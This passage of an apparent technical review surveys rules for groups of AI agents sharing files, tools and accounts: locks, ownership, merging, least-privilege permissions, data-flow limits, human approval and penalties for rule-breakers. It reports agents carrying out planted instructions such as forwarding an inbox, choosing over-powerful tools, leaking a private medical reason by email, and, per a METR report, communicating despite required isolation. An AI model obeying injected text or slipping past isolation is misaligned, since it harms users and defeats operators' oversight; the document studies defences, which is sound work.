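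AgentRoom combines automatic merging with claims on whole files. An agent asks to claim a file before writing to it, and the system refuses if another agent has already claimed it. But the claims are advisory, so an agent can still write to a file it has not claimed. Agents can also post messages and see what the others are doing.

Cho and Lee asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build a financial ledger with at least 15 files in about ten minutes. The same model then graded each result from 0 to 1:

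| Arrangement | Runs | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents in separate folders, merged at the end | 12 | 0.456 |
| One agent | 32 | 0.544 |
| Two agents with automatic merging | 11 | 0.575 |
| The same, with instructions to coordinate | 7 | 0.588 |
| The same, with claims and messages | 14 | 0.669 |

The low grade for separate folders is weak evidence against separate copies in general, because the merge was unusually crude. When both agents had written a file with the same name, the later version replaced the earlier one, whereas Git would have tried to combine them. The lone agent had the same time as the pairs but only about half their computing power. The last increase in the table, from 0.588 to 0.669, could be due to chance.

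There is better evidence that working in pairs keeps agents from giving up. Across four tasks and three models, lone agents abandoned the job early in 40 of 131 runs, and pairs using AgentRoom did so in 5 of 94. But adding more agents lowered the average grade on the ledger, to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four, while total computation kept rising. Cho and Lee do not know why the grade fell, but the number of messages grew faster than the number of agents.

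Advisory claims had one advantage over strict locks, in that agents could still correct errors in files their partners had claimed. Agents did so in two of six runs that Cho and Lee examined.

### Fixed ownership

An owner is responsible for part of a project for the whole job, so agents do not have to request a lock for each edit. Cursor adopted this approach after its locks failed. Planners divide the goal into areas, each planner owns one area, and workers carry out single tasks within it. According to Lin, planners must also make sure that no question has to be decided in more than one area, which is meant to prevent duplicated designs.

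Mediratta and colleagues found that ownership also helped when agents had to agree on an owner themselves. When two agents with competing tasks knew each other's requirements and could exchange messages, they made one of them responsible for the disputed code in 85% of their conversations. These runs succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without an owner. The agents may have chosen to appoint an owner more often on easier tasks, which could explain some of the difference.

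Ownership makes it harder for an agent to change code outside its own area. Lin reports that agents avoided central code even when it needed changing. Cursor therefore lets an agent make a small change outside its area if it leaves a comment explaining why. If the change stops other parts of the program from compiling, the agents responsible for those parts read the comment and update their code.

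Some files have no owner because every agent needs to add a few lines to them. In one of Cursor's older runs, 1,173 agents changed the same file and caused 7,771 conflicts. When a file grows too large, Cursor's newer system blocks commits to it until an agent splits it up.

After this and several other changes, conflicts fell from more than 70,000 in under two hours to fewer than 1,000 in four hours. This comparison overstates the effect of the new rules, because the older run also made commits about 70 times as fast. If the newer run kept a steady pace, it made roughly 2,000 commits, so conflicts per commit fell from about 1 to less than 0.5. Most of the drop in total conflicts came from making fewer commits. The newer run still achieved more, passing 80% of SQLite's tests in four hours, while Cursor had to pause the older one.

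### Separate copies and late merges

When each agent has its own copy of the project, agents don't wait for each other or lose unfinished work, but they discover conflicts only when they merge their changes, after the work is done.

Giving each agent its own copy of the files can be worthwhile when tasks are independent. Bernstein's *Ten worktrees, ten agents, one merge train* (2026) describes ten agents that wrote ten features in separate copies, changing about 12,000 lines in total, with three conflicts when the work was merged. Bernstein is a tool for running several agents, so its makers have an interest in the result. Anthropic (2026) reports that Cursor gives agents their own virtual machines and that this system produces over 30% of the pull requests Cursor merges internally.

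Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a larger project at Anthropic, in which sixteen agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. Each agent had its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same error, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's solutions. A stricter lock would have left fifteen agents idle. Carlini instead split up the work by compiling most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. The agents then ran into different errors and could work on them in parallel.

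Copies also take up space. Giving every agent its own copy of Bun would have filled the disk, so Sumner used four copies with 16 agents in each, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. He forbade the agents within each copy to run slow commands, such as compiling, or the Git commands that had destroyed work. The agents translated 535,496 lines in about two days.

Mediratta and colleagues tested the harder case, where two people independently give agents tasks that affect each other. In complementary tasks, the agents' code has to work together, like the function that returns a list and the code that uses it. In competing tasks, both agents have to change the same passage, and a correct solution must satisfy both requirements. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 35 complementary and 50 competing pairs of tasks. Token use is relative to one agent that received both requirements:

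| Arrangement | Complementary: success | Tokens | Competing: success | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 86% | 1.00 | 62% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 77% | 1.12 | 54% | 1.18 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 57% | 1.14 | 16% | 1.17 |
| Two at once, each told that the other exists | 60% | 1.21 | 26% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, exchanging messages | 63% | 1.43 | 20% | 1.42 |
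| Two at once, announcing and agreeing on changes | 71% | 1.43 | 22% | 1.63 |
| Two at once, exchanging messages and knowing both requirements | 83% | 1.31 | 56% | 2.74 |

Six other combinations of software and open-weight models (models published for anyone to run) showed the same pattern. On average, when agents worked at the same time without knowing of each other, success fell from 72% to 53% on complementary tasks and from 60% to 19% on competing ones. Taking turns brought it back to 71% and 60%.

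Testing each agent's work separately would have missed many of these failures. In 58% of the failures on competing tasks where agents worked at the same time, both halves passed their own tests, but no way of merging them passed the joint tests. In 53% of the failures on complementary tasks, the halves merged cleanly but then failed because they used different names or forms of data.

Messages helped little because agents read them too late. Most agents sent a message before they began editing, but recipients read only 21% to 23% of messages before their own first edit and never read about a third of them. A designer could try making agents read their messages before they edit any files, though Mediratta and colleagues did not test this as a fixed rule.

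The tasks were chosen because they require coordination, so the failure rates apply only where tasks interact and do not measure how often that happens.

Cursor's accounts differ on who should resolve merge conflicts. In early 2026, Lin wrote that Cursor had removed a central agent for merging work because it created delays and the workers could resolve conflicts themselves. Lin later wrote that workers are bad at this, because they tend to overwrite the other change or abandon their own, and described a neutral agent that resolves conflicts for them. One possible reason for the reversal is that the original agent handled all the work, while the newer one steps in only when there is a conflict.

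Requiring every commit to be free of errors can also slow merging. When Cursor did this, one small mistake could stop the whole group of agents, and many of them tried to fix it at once. Lin found it better to accept a low, steady rate of errors and have an agent clean up the code before release.

### Choosing a rule

Each rule leaves some kinds of failure in place:

| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves | Main cost |
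|---|---|---|---|
| Lock on a whole file | Simultaneous edits to the file | Repeated tasks, mismatches between files | Waiting |
| Claim on part of a file | Overlaps that agents declare | Dependencies nobody declared | Building adapters, planning edits in advance |
| Fixed ownership | Most overlapping edits, some repeated work | Mismatches where areas meet | Planning, slow changes across areas |
| Separate copies | Interference during the work | Conflicts and mismatches at the merge | Storage, merging, redoing work |
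| Automatic merging | Lost text | Code that does not fit together | Testing and repair |

None of these rules reliably prevents two agents from doing the same task, so a shared record of claimed and finished tasks is useful with any of them.

The choice among these rules depends mainly on how separable the tasks are and how difficult a late merge would be. Cho and Lee give a formula for the chance that at least two agents pick the same file if each picks one at random. With five files, the chance is 20% for two agents and 81% for four. Spreading the four agents' work over 50 files would reduce it to about 12%. Dividing a project into more files can therefore prevent as many overlaps as a rule, as long as the files do not depend closely on each other.

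If tasks are separable and changes are easy to merge, giving each agent a separate copy of the files is the natural choice. The designer doesn't need to predict which changes will clash, because Git can detect this. Subramanian and colleagues measured a median of 0.02 seconds for a trial merge, so checking all 190 pairs among 20 open pull requests would take about four seconds at that speed. Running this check every few minutes would reveal textual conflicts before agents had much work to redo.

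Delaying work to avoid conflicts slows the job much more. In simulations by Subramanian and colleagues based on 97 repositories, doing all pull requests one at a time made the job take 167% longer in the median case. When only the pull requests that a program predicted would change the same file were delayed, 92% of such overlaps were avoided, but the job still took 65% longer. Even with perfect prediction, it took 33% longer. The simulations assumed that agents would not change their plans in response to a delay.

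Claiming files in advance makes more sense when merging later is difficult or slow. Git cannot usefully combine two versions of an image, for example, and some projects need hours of testing after every merge. A lock on one file delays only the agents that need that file, unlike Cursor's lock on the task list, which every agent needed. A shared settings file works well with a single owner, because many agents need to add a line or two but few need to understand the whole file.

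When tasks are not separable, the results from Mediratta and colleagues favour giving both requirements to one agent. If different people control the agents and nobody can combine the requests, the agents can take turns. Mediratta and colleagues did not measure time, but a rough calculation shows when turns are worthwhile. Suppose each agent's work takes an hour, merging takes no time, tests catch every failure, and a failed pair starts again with the same chance of success. With the success rates for Claude Opus 4.8, the averages per success would be:

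| Tasks | Arrangement | Hours | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | At once, unaware | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Complementary | One after the other | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Competing | At once, unaware | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Competing | One after the other | 3.7 | 2.2 |

When agents have complementary tasks, working at the same time is faster but uses more tokens, so it suits urgent work. When their tasks compete, taking turns is faster and uses fewer tokens. But taking turns becomes impractical in a large group. If a hundred agents each needed an hour with the same passage, the last would wait more than four days to start, so the designer would do better to split the passage up or put one agent in charge of it.

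## Rules for agents that share tools and accounts

An email or a payment is hard to undo, unlike an edit to a file in Git, and agents cannot work on separate copies of a mailbox or a bank account. Rules for tools and accounts therefore have to prevent more of the damage.

The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs. It also applies to an agent working alone, but sharing tools and accounts adds several problems.

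### What sharing adds

When several agents use one login, the account's records don't show which agent did what. If a customer's file disappears, the operator may never learn which agent deleted it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists failures that nobody can trace to a particular call among the threats to such systems. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a failure in a group is hard to contain until somebody knows which agent, message and step caused it. The operator also can't cut off just one agent, because changing the password stops all of them.

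One agent can also use up a shared quota. Suppose ten agents share 1,000 requests an hour to an outside service, and one gets stuck and retries every two seconds. It will use up the hour's requests in about 33 minutes. Giving each agent an equal quota would prevent this but waste the requests idle agents don't use. A compromise is to reserve 50 requests for each agent and let them compete for the other 500. The stuck agent can then take at most 550, and every other agent still has its 50.

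An agent that delegates a task can pass on more authority than the task needs. If a coordinator lends a sub-agent its login, the sub-agent can do everything the login permits, even if it only has to look up a date. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that OAuth, a common standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf, can record who acted for whom but does not narrow the permissions at each handoff.

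### Counting the cost

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests of least privilege should count not only attacks prevented but also wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users. Many tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. In some runs, the data the agent reads contains a planted harmful instruction.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) measures both the share of harmless calls that a rule blocks and the share of harmless tasks with at least one blocked call. The second figure can be much larger. If a rule blocks 2% of harmless calls at random and each task takes ten calls, about 18% of harmless tasks will have at least one call blocked. Some agents will finish the task another way, so the number of completed tasks better measures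 what users lose.

The restrictions below are ordered roughly from the strictest, which forbids every change, to the loosest, which permits anything a person approves. Almost all the measurements come from agents working alone.

### Read-only access

Agents that can only read can share an account without undoing each other's work. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes read-only access as the default for its coding agent, Claude Code, which must ask permission before it changes a file or runs most commands. Read-only access suits research and monitoring, but most other tasks require an agent to change something.

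It also does not make agents harmless. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) rates AgentDojo's tool for reading received mail as highly sensitive and its tool for sending mail as only moderately sensitive. An agent that reads private mail can leak it through any outside connection.

Anthropic therefore offers a sandbox in which the agent can change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. Anthropic considers both limits necessary, since an agent with unrestricted network access could send out a secret key, and one with unrestricted file access could get around the network limit. Anthropic measured the sandbox's effect on approval prompts but not on completed tasks.

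### Showing tools only when a task needs them

Letting an agent choose its own tools is risky. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models often chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have been enough, especially after a temporary failure.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a system that decides at each step which tools an agent can see. Suppose the task is to reply to Dana's email about the budget. The agent first sees tools for finding and reading the email, then one for drafting a reply. The sending tool appears only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If the task is only to summarise the email, the sending tool never appears.

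They tested the system on 182 tasks with 100 tools. The agent was a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction if it could see the necessary tool:

| Tools shown | Tasks completed | Risky tools visible per step | Planted instructions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 26 | 100% |
| Those needed for the next step | 100% | 0.20 | 25% |
| Those needed and authorised | 100% | 0.18 | 0% |

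Seven language models gave the same results for the last two rows on the planted instructions, and completed every task that required an authorised risky action. The authorisation check raised average token use per task by 17%, from 2,101 to 2,456, because confirming a recipient can take an extra step. The system still uses fewer tokens than having no restriction, since Iyer and Babu estimate that describing all 100 tools at every step would have taken about 22 times as much text.

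Poor settings can also cause tasks to fail. The system chooses a route to the goal by counting the steps and adding a penalty for risky tools. When the penalty for an irreversible action was two steps, the system kept choosing short, risky routes and then withholding the tool they depended on. Completion fell to 89%, and half the tasks that needed an authorised risky action failed. When the penalty was eight steps, the system chose longer routes that it could authorise, and every task succeeded.

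Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks and risk ratings themselves, used prepared replies instead of real services, and left groups of agents to future work. In a group, a confirmation would also have to specify the agent and message it covers. Otherwise, confirming a recipient for one agent could let another agent use the sending tool.

### Limits on arguments and spending

An operator can also leave a tool available but limit the values an agent may give it. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines such rules in three parts: an event, a condition to check and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. Before any transfer, the rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, requires the user to confirm. The son's payment goes through without delay, but a payment to a new colleague also called Bob would have to wait for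 the user's confirmation.

Rules of this kind prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions in tests and added only milliseconds of delay. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for household robots, 95.56% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 70.96% of the hazards. These tests, too, used single agents.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) lets the limits on an agent change during a task. Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email requests. At first the agent may only search for that email, which asks for a summary of recent mail on Slack, a messaging service. A language model then proposes permission to read recent mail and post to Slack. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the system narrows the Slack permission to messages addressed to that name. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the system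 blocks the attempt because no rule permits it.

A separate program checks every proposed change to the rules. If the new rules permit nothing that the old ones did not, they take effect at once. Otherwise they need approval, as 6% of updates did. On AgentDojo, the system cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when it approved every request automatically. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks as before. Removing whole tools instead left more tasks unfinished and stopped fewer attacks, because that approach could not permit one use of a tool while blocking another.

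Restrictions may reduce task completion more in other settings. Muruaga reran Progent with handwritten rules and a newer model, and agents completed 88.5% of office tasks and 59.7% of banking tasks during attacks. Muruaga's unrestricted agents completed 96.2% and 68.8%, which suggests a loss of eight or nine percentage points if the two set-ups were otherwise alike. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand.

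If three agents share an account and each may spend $100 a day, together they can spend $300. A shared limit of $100 avoids this, but two agents might both see $100 remaining and each spend $80. Muruaga's system therefore deducts the amount from the budget before the action goes ahead, in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

### Separate credentials

If each agent has its own credential, the operator can see what each one did and cut off one without stopping the rest. When a service offers only one login, the operator could put an intermediary program between the agents and the service, and give each agent a different credential for that program. Anthropic does something similar when Claude Code runs in the cloud. The agent holds a limited credential that works only with an intermediary. The intermediary checks, for example, that the agent is sending its changes to the right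 branch, and then adds the real credential.

Enforcing these rules mostly takes engineering work and upkeep. Muruaga's software checks the agent's identity, permissions and budget and records every action. Excluding network delays, 99% of these checks took 0.24 milliseconds or less on an otherwise idle computer.

Giving each agent its own credential does not by itself restrict what the agents can do. If every credential can cancel any job, as the service account in Kanchi's example could, the operator will know which agent cancelled a job, but the job will still be lost.

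### Narrower rights for sub-agents

In Muruaga's system, a sub-agent receives only the permissions that its role allows and the delegating agent already has. Prohibitions accumulate, and money already spent still counts against the limit. Suppose a coordinator may read mail, send mail and spend $500, of which it has spent $200. A sub-agent whose role covers reading mail and making payments can then read mail and spend at most $300, but it cannot send mail. Muruaga proves that, under these rules, a sub-agent can never do more damage than the agent above it could.

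The software gave the expected answer in all 99 test scenarios, which had chains of two to eight hand-offs. They tested whether permissions narrowed correctly, so they don't measure how many delegated tasks would fail. Some probably would, because an agent cannot regain a permission during the same session. For example, a sub-agent without permission to send mail has to give the task back if it discovers halfway through that it needs to send some.

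### Limits on where data may flow

Some harms come from combining two permitted actions. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, telling them the reason. Nobody has attacked the agent, and it needs both the calendar and the mailbox to do its job.

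The bluntest remedy is to forbid the agent to send email after it has read the calendar, but this would stop all notices of changed meetings. Doshi and colleagues suggest finer rules that rely on a label attached to each piece of data. The system would block private details from reaching an email, require one notice to every attendee after a change, let those notices go out without confirmation, and ask the user about doubtful cases. When they checked a formal model of this system, they found ways for private data to leak if the rules were removed. They found no leaks with the rules in place, at least in the sequences they examined, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. They have not yet measured how a working system performs.

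*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes editing data instead of refusing to provide it, as another way to lose less work. For example, a junior analyst who asks for a financial report could get a summary without client names. This proposal is also untested.

Muruaga's system does have test results. It keeps a history of each session and refuses an action that would complete a forbidden combination, such as reading confidential data and then sending an external message. The main tests used AgentDojo, with a planted instruction in every run. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed:

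| Tasks | No restrictions | Restrictions, approvals refused | Restrictions, approvals granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2 | 81.5 | 86.7 |
| Banking | 68.8 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Travel | 59.8 | 55.7 | 60.0 |
| Messaging | 73.0 | 56.5 | 60.0 |

Overall, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person approved the actions that needed only approval. The data-flow rules account for only part of these losses, which come from all of Muruaga's restrictions, including the limits on which actions fit the task.

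Muruaga measured the benefit by making a second model attempt the harmful action in every run. The restrictions reduced the success rate of attempts to send data or money out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of task, to zero. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destruction and from 90.5% to 12.1% for tampering. Most of the harmful actions that still succeeded were of the same type as the user's own task, such as creating a calendar event. The list of forbidden combinations also has to be complete. On another benchmark, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%.

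### Human approval

A rule that an agent must ask first makes the agent wait and takes up the attention of the person who answers, even though it forbids nothing outright. If 100 prompts take 20 seconds each, answering them takes about 33 minutes, even if the answer is always yes.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Many of these requests are harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they examine an occasional, substantial request more closely than a stream of small ones.

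Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous request each among ordinary approval prompts. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. When almost every request is safe, a person who approves without reading saves time and rarely sees a bad result, so the habit grows. Frequent prompts therefore take more of people's time while providing less protection.

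Permission prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts disabled, and that nearly half of active users of the command-line version have rules that let the agent run any command, or rules with practically the same effect.

An operator can keep approval useful by asking for it less often. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced prompts by 84%, which would cut the 100 prompts above to 16 and the 33 minutes to about five. But sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that somebody has to configure each new capability. Progent asks for approval only when permissions would widen. When people reviewed the initial rules and every such request, none of the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded.

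Another option is an automatic reviewer. Anthropic's reviewer stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), using a few extra tokens per action. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers may have been less careful in an unfamiliar test environment than with their own files, but the gap between the reviewer and the testers is still very large. Anthropic also found serious, unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between them could explain part of that result.

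A person who approves actions for a group can become a bottleneck, like any central coordinator. If twenty agents each ask ten questions an hour, that person gets a question every 18 seconds on average.

### From single agents to groups

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on one group of agents, a coordinator and six specialists for jobs such as banking, travel and Slack. Progent prevented more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it, and the group completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. But all the agents worked for the same user under the same rules, so the test did not show whether narrower rights for each specialist would have worked better.

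*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) observes that most work on agents' permissions deals with individual agents, and proposes checking in advance how the permissions of an organisation's agents could combine. Because permissions can combine across agents, Muruaga's session history has to cover every agent that can pass data to another. The system must also check requests one at a time, so that two agents cannot complete a forbidden combination at the same moment.

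A shared history may block far more legitimate work than the tests on single agents suggest. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of reading something confidential in a session, after which it may not send external messages. This ban would affect a lone agent in one session in ten. If ten agents share a history, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them reads something confidential, and the ban then stops all ten from sending external messages unless their declared task permits doing so after reading confidential data. Tracking which agents received the data would avoid much of this loss, but the operator would have to monitor every message between agents.

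### Three agents with one mailbox, calendar and payment account

In this invented example, one agent at a firm answers mail, another arranges meetings and a third pays invoices. Their accounts allow nine actions: read, send and delete mail; view, change and cancel events; view transactions, make payments and change a supplier's bank details. Six of these alter something and could do harm. If all three agents share one login with every permission, each can take all six, which makes 18 combinations of agent and potentially harmful action.

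The operator could instead give each agent a narrow set:

| Agent | Permissions | Tasks per week | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read and send mail, view calendar | 50 | 3 that need a meeting booked, 2 that need mail deleted |
| Calendar | View, change and cancel events | 30 | 10 that need a notice to attendees |
| Payments | Read mail, view transactions, make payments | 20 | 3 that need new bank details |

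Only four possible harmful actions remain, since the mail agent can send, the calendar agent can change and cancel, and the payments agent can pay. Every task ends in a change of some sort, so the alternatives compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Legitimate tasks blocked, out of 100 | Possible harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| One common set with every permission | 0 | 18 |
| One common set, read-only | 100 | 0 |
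| Three narrow sets | 18 | 4 |
| Three narrow sets, and the calendar agent may email attendees | 8 | 5 |

With the three narrow sets, agents can pass 13 of the 18 blocked tasks to another agent that has the right permission, and a person can do the other five. If each hand-off takes two minutes and a person needs five minutes per task, the narrow sets add 51 minutes a week. Letting the calendar agent email attendees reduces this to 31 minutes. The operator can limit the added risk by allowing only a fixed message with the new time and place. This limit would also have kept the reason for the medical appointment private.

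The count gives a cancelled meeting and an emptied bank account the same weight, so the operator should also look at the largest possible loss. If the account holds $10,000, any of the three agents could spend it all under the common set, but only one could under the narrow sets. Adding a weekly limit of $2,000 would cap the loss without blocking any task, as long as the week's invoices totaled less than that.

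Suppose a strange email then goes out from the firm's address. With the common login, the operator has to stop all three agents to be safe, which delays all 100 of the week's tasks. With the original narrow sets, only the mail agent could have sent it. Stopping that agent delays its 50 tasks and the ten notices it sends for the calendar agent, but invoices still get paid.

The operator also needs to limit hand-offs between agents. The payments agent cannot send mail, but it could pass bank details to the mail agent, which could send them out. None of the 100 tasks requires the payments agent to make requests of the mail agent, so the operator can bar those requests without blocking any work. The mail agent needs to accept only the name of an event from the calendar agent, since it can look up the time and attendees itself.

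## Making a rule hold when agents may break it

Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that every agent obeys the law. According to Tennenholtz, this assumption suits a system whose designer also supplies the agents, but obeying some laws may be irrational when each agent has a different designer.

*On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) describes a warehouse where robots from several designers fetch equipment. The robots are subject to a law that includes traffic rules and a duty to return every tool to its storage place. The law works well until a new designer, under pressure to deliver better performance, builds a robot that does not return tools. That robot saves the time of the return trip and can still find the tools it needs, because the others put theirs back. The other robots fail in their tasks because tools are missing.

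Agents can also break a law by accident. *Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) gives the example of a message that fails to arrive. The cause affects the choice of remedy. The threat of punishment may deter a designer who would break the law to gain an advantage, but it won't repair a faulty sensor that makes an agent break the law by accident.

### Preventing an action or punishing it

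An operator can make a forbidden action impossible, or leave it possible and punish agents that take it. Permission systems make forbidden actions impossible for agents that use tools and accounts. For agents that learn by trial and error, a program called a shield can do the same by checking each action before it takes effect and replacing any that would break the rule.

Suppose two learning robots approach the same square from different sides and both choose to move forward. A shield that checks both choices can let one robot go and make the other wait. If the robots need three squares to brake, the shield has to act three squares earlier, so it must recognise every state from which a collision is unavoidable. But it protects the robots from the start of training, when their choices are nearly random.

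A shield needs a correct model of the environment, and it has to check every relevant action before an agent takes it. Wang, Fang and colleagues, in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, point out that shields depend on prior knowledge or hand-written conditions, which makes them hard to adapt when rules change often. Agents may also find a route that a barrier doesn't cover. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in a July evaluation had communicated with each other even though they were supposed to be isolated.

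Punishment requires less foresight. The operator can read the logs afterwards and check only a sample, but has to work out which agent to blame. Shi and Naumov's laws, which always leave someone responsible, would help the operator do this. To deter an agent that weighs gains against losses, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain. If breaking a rule saves 10 minutes, the agent must lose more than 40 minutes when inspections catch one violation in four, and more than 200 when they catch one in twenty.

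Punishing violations leaves more room for justified exceptions than preventing them does. Suppose an agent that keeps a lock past its time limit delays the others by 30 minutes. If one violation in four is detected, a penalty of 120 minutes makes the expected penalty equal to the harm. An agent that would save 10 minutes by keeping the lock then has a reason to release it, while one that would lose three hours of work by releasing it has a reason to keep it. Software that took the lock away at the time limit would treat both agents the same, unless the designer had thought of the exception.

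| | Make the action impossible | Allow it and punish it |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator must observe | Every attempt, before it takes effect | A sample of violations, and who committed them |
| Main cost | Modelling the environment, checking every action | Inspections, and harm from violations that still happen |
| Accidental violations | Stops them | Does not deter them |
| Justified exceptions | Only those the designer foresaw | Any that are worth the penalty |

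*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing what kind of disobedience has occurred before deciding how to respond. The proposed system would punish some violations and also record them as signs that the rule may need reform. It would also punish trolls, but without letting them influence the reform.

Preventing a violation is better than penalising it when the harm is irreversible, since a penalty can't restore a deleted database. Prevention is also better when the agent has nothing to lose. For example, a penalty next week has no effect on a copy of a language model that stops running when its task ends. The operator could instead penalise the company that built the agent, since the company can change the next version, or apply the penalties during training.

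### Training agents on rules in ordinary language

Penalties in training normally require someone to turn each rule into a numerical formula. This is awkward for a rule such as "keep left unless overtaking", which depends on context and may differ between countries. Wang and colleagues use language models to calculate the penalties from the rule's wording.

Before training, a language model condenses the rule into one short sentence. At each step, a program describes in words what each robot observes, and a small language model judges whether the robot is breaking the rule. If so, the robot receives a penalty that depends on how closely the description matches the subject of the rule. The robots learn to maximize reward while keeping these penalties low.

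In one test, two simulated walking robots had to reach targets without breaking a rule about obstacles and collisions. These are averages over three training runs:

| Training | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Robots receive the rule but no penalties | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Robots receive the rule and penalties | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| Random numbers replace the rule | 13.9 | 34.5 |
| Penalties ignore whether the robot broke the rule | 5.1 | 4.8 |

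Penalties reduced violations by 74%. The small loss of reward could be due to chance. Robots that received the rule without penalties had the information to obey it but no incentive to do so. In the last row, robots received penalties for being in situations like those the rule covers, even if they had done nothing wrong. They became so cautious that they earned less than half as much.

The method lowered rewards by 10% to 15% in some driving tests with rules from the UK Highway Code. It never eliminated violations, and Wang and colleagues suggest combining it with a shield. The rules they tested mostly concerned a robot's immediate surroundings or pairs of robots, so the results provide little evidence about rules for a whole group, such as a limit on total use of a resource.

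### How many offenders a law can survive

If some agents are likely to break a law, its designer needs to know how many disobedient agents it can tolerate. Ågotnes and colleagues study which agents, and what proportion of the population, must comply for a law to achieve its aim. They also use logical formulas to express more complicated conditions on who must comply. A law tolerates *k* disobedient agents if it still achieves its aim whichever *k* agents ignore it.

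In the river example, three factories share a river, and the fish die only if all three dump waste on the same day. The example shows how much laws can differ.

| Law | Bans | Who must comply to protect the fish | Offenders it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different factory may not dump each day | 3 | All three | None |
| Each factory has its own day | 6 | Any two | One |
| Factory A may never dump | 3 | A | None if A is the offender, two otherwise |

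Under the first law, two factories may dump on any day, so the fish die if the third joins them. If each factory has its own day and one breaks the law, at most two dump on the same day, and the fish survive. The law that closes factory A fails if A breaks it, but otherwise works whatever B and C do. A designer who owned A could rely on this law even if the other owners were untrustworthy, although A would have to stop working.

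The second law has three more bans than it needs when everyone obeys, and these let it achieve its goals even when one agent breaks it. A minimal law does not achieve all its goals when an agent it restricts ignores it. If it did, the designer could have exempted that agent from the start, so the law would not have been minimal. This argument assumes that the law may treat agents differently, but it suggests that a designer who expects violations should sometimes keep restrictions that would be unnecessary if every agent obeyed.

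### Six kinds of rogue robot

Southey simulated what happens when a single robot breaks Traffic Law 2, the law of one-way streets on a grid. This is a student paper that tests one grid and one rogue at a time, so the pattern is more informative than the exact numbers. In each simulation, a rogue joined eight law-abiding robots for ten million steps. The figures are for a typical law-abiding robot:

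| Rogue | Behaviour | Steps per goal | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 158 | 0 |
| Chaotic | Moves at random | 158 | 6,022 |
| Corpse | Obeys the law but keeps breaking down | 165 | 0 |
| Anarchist | Parks on a junction | Almost no goals reached | 0 |
| Stalker | Chases robots and runs into them | 158 | 12,063 |
| Cutthroat | Takes the shortest path, ignoring others | 158 | 2,004 |
| Gentleman | Takes the shortest path, avoiding others | 158 | 0 |

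The Anarchist did by far the most damage, without hitting anyone. Law-abiding robots never enter an occupied square, so within 300 steps all eight were stuck behind it. The law still met its safety goal but failed completely at its liveness goal. The Corpse also stood still about half the time, but added only about 4% to journey times because it always started again. A robot that broke down permanently on a junction would do as much harm as the Anarchist, even though nobody intended it.

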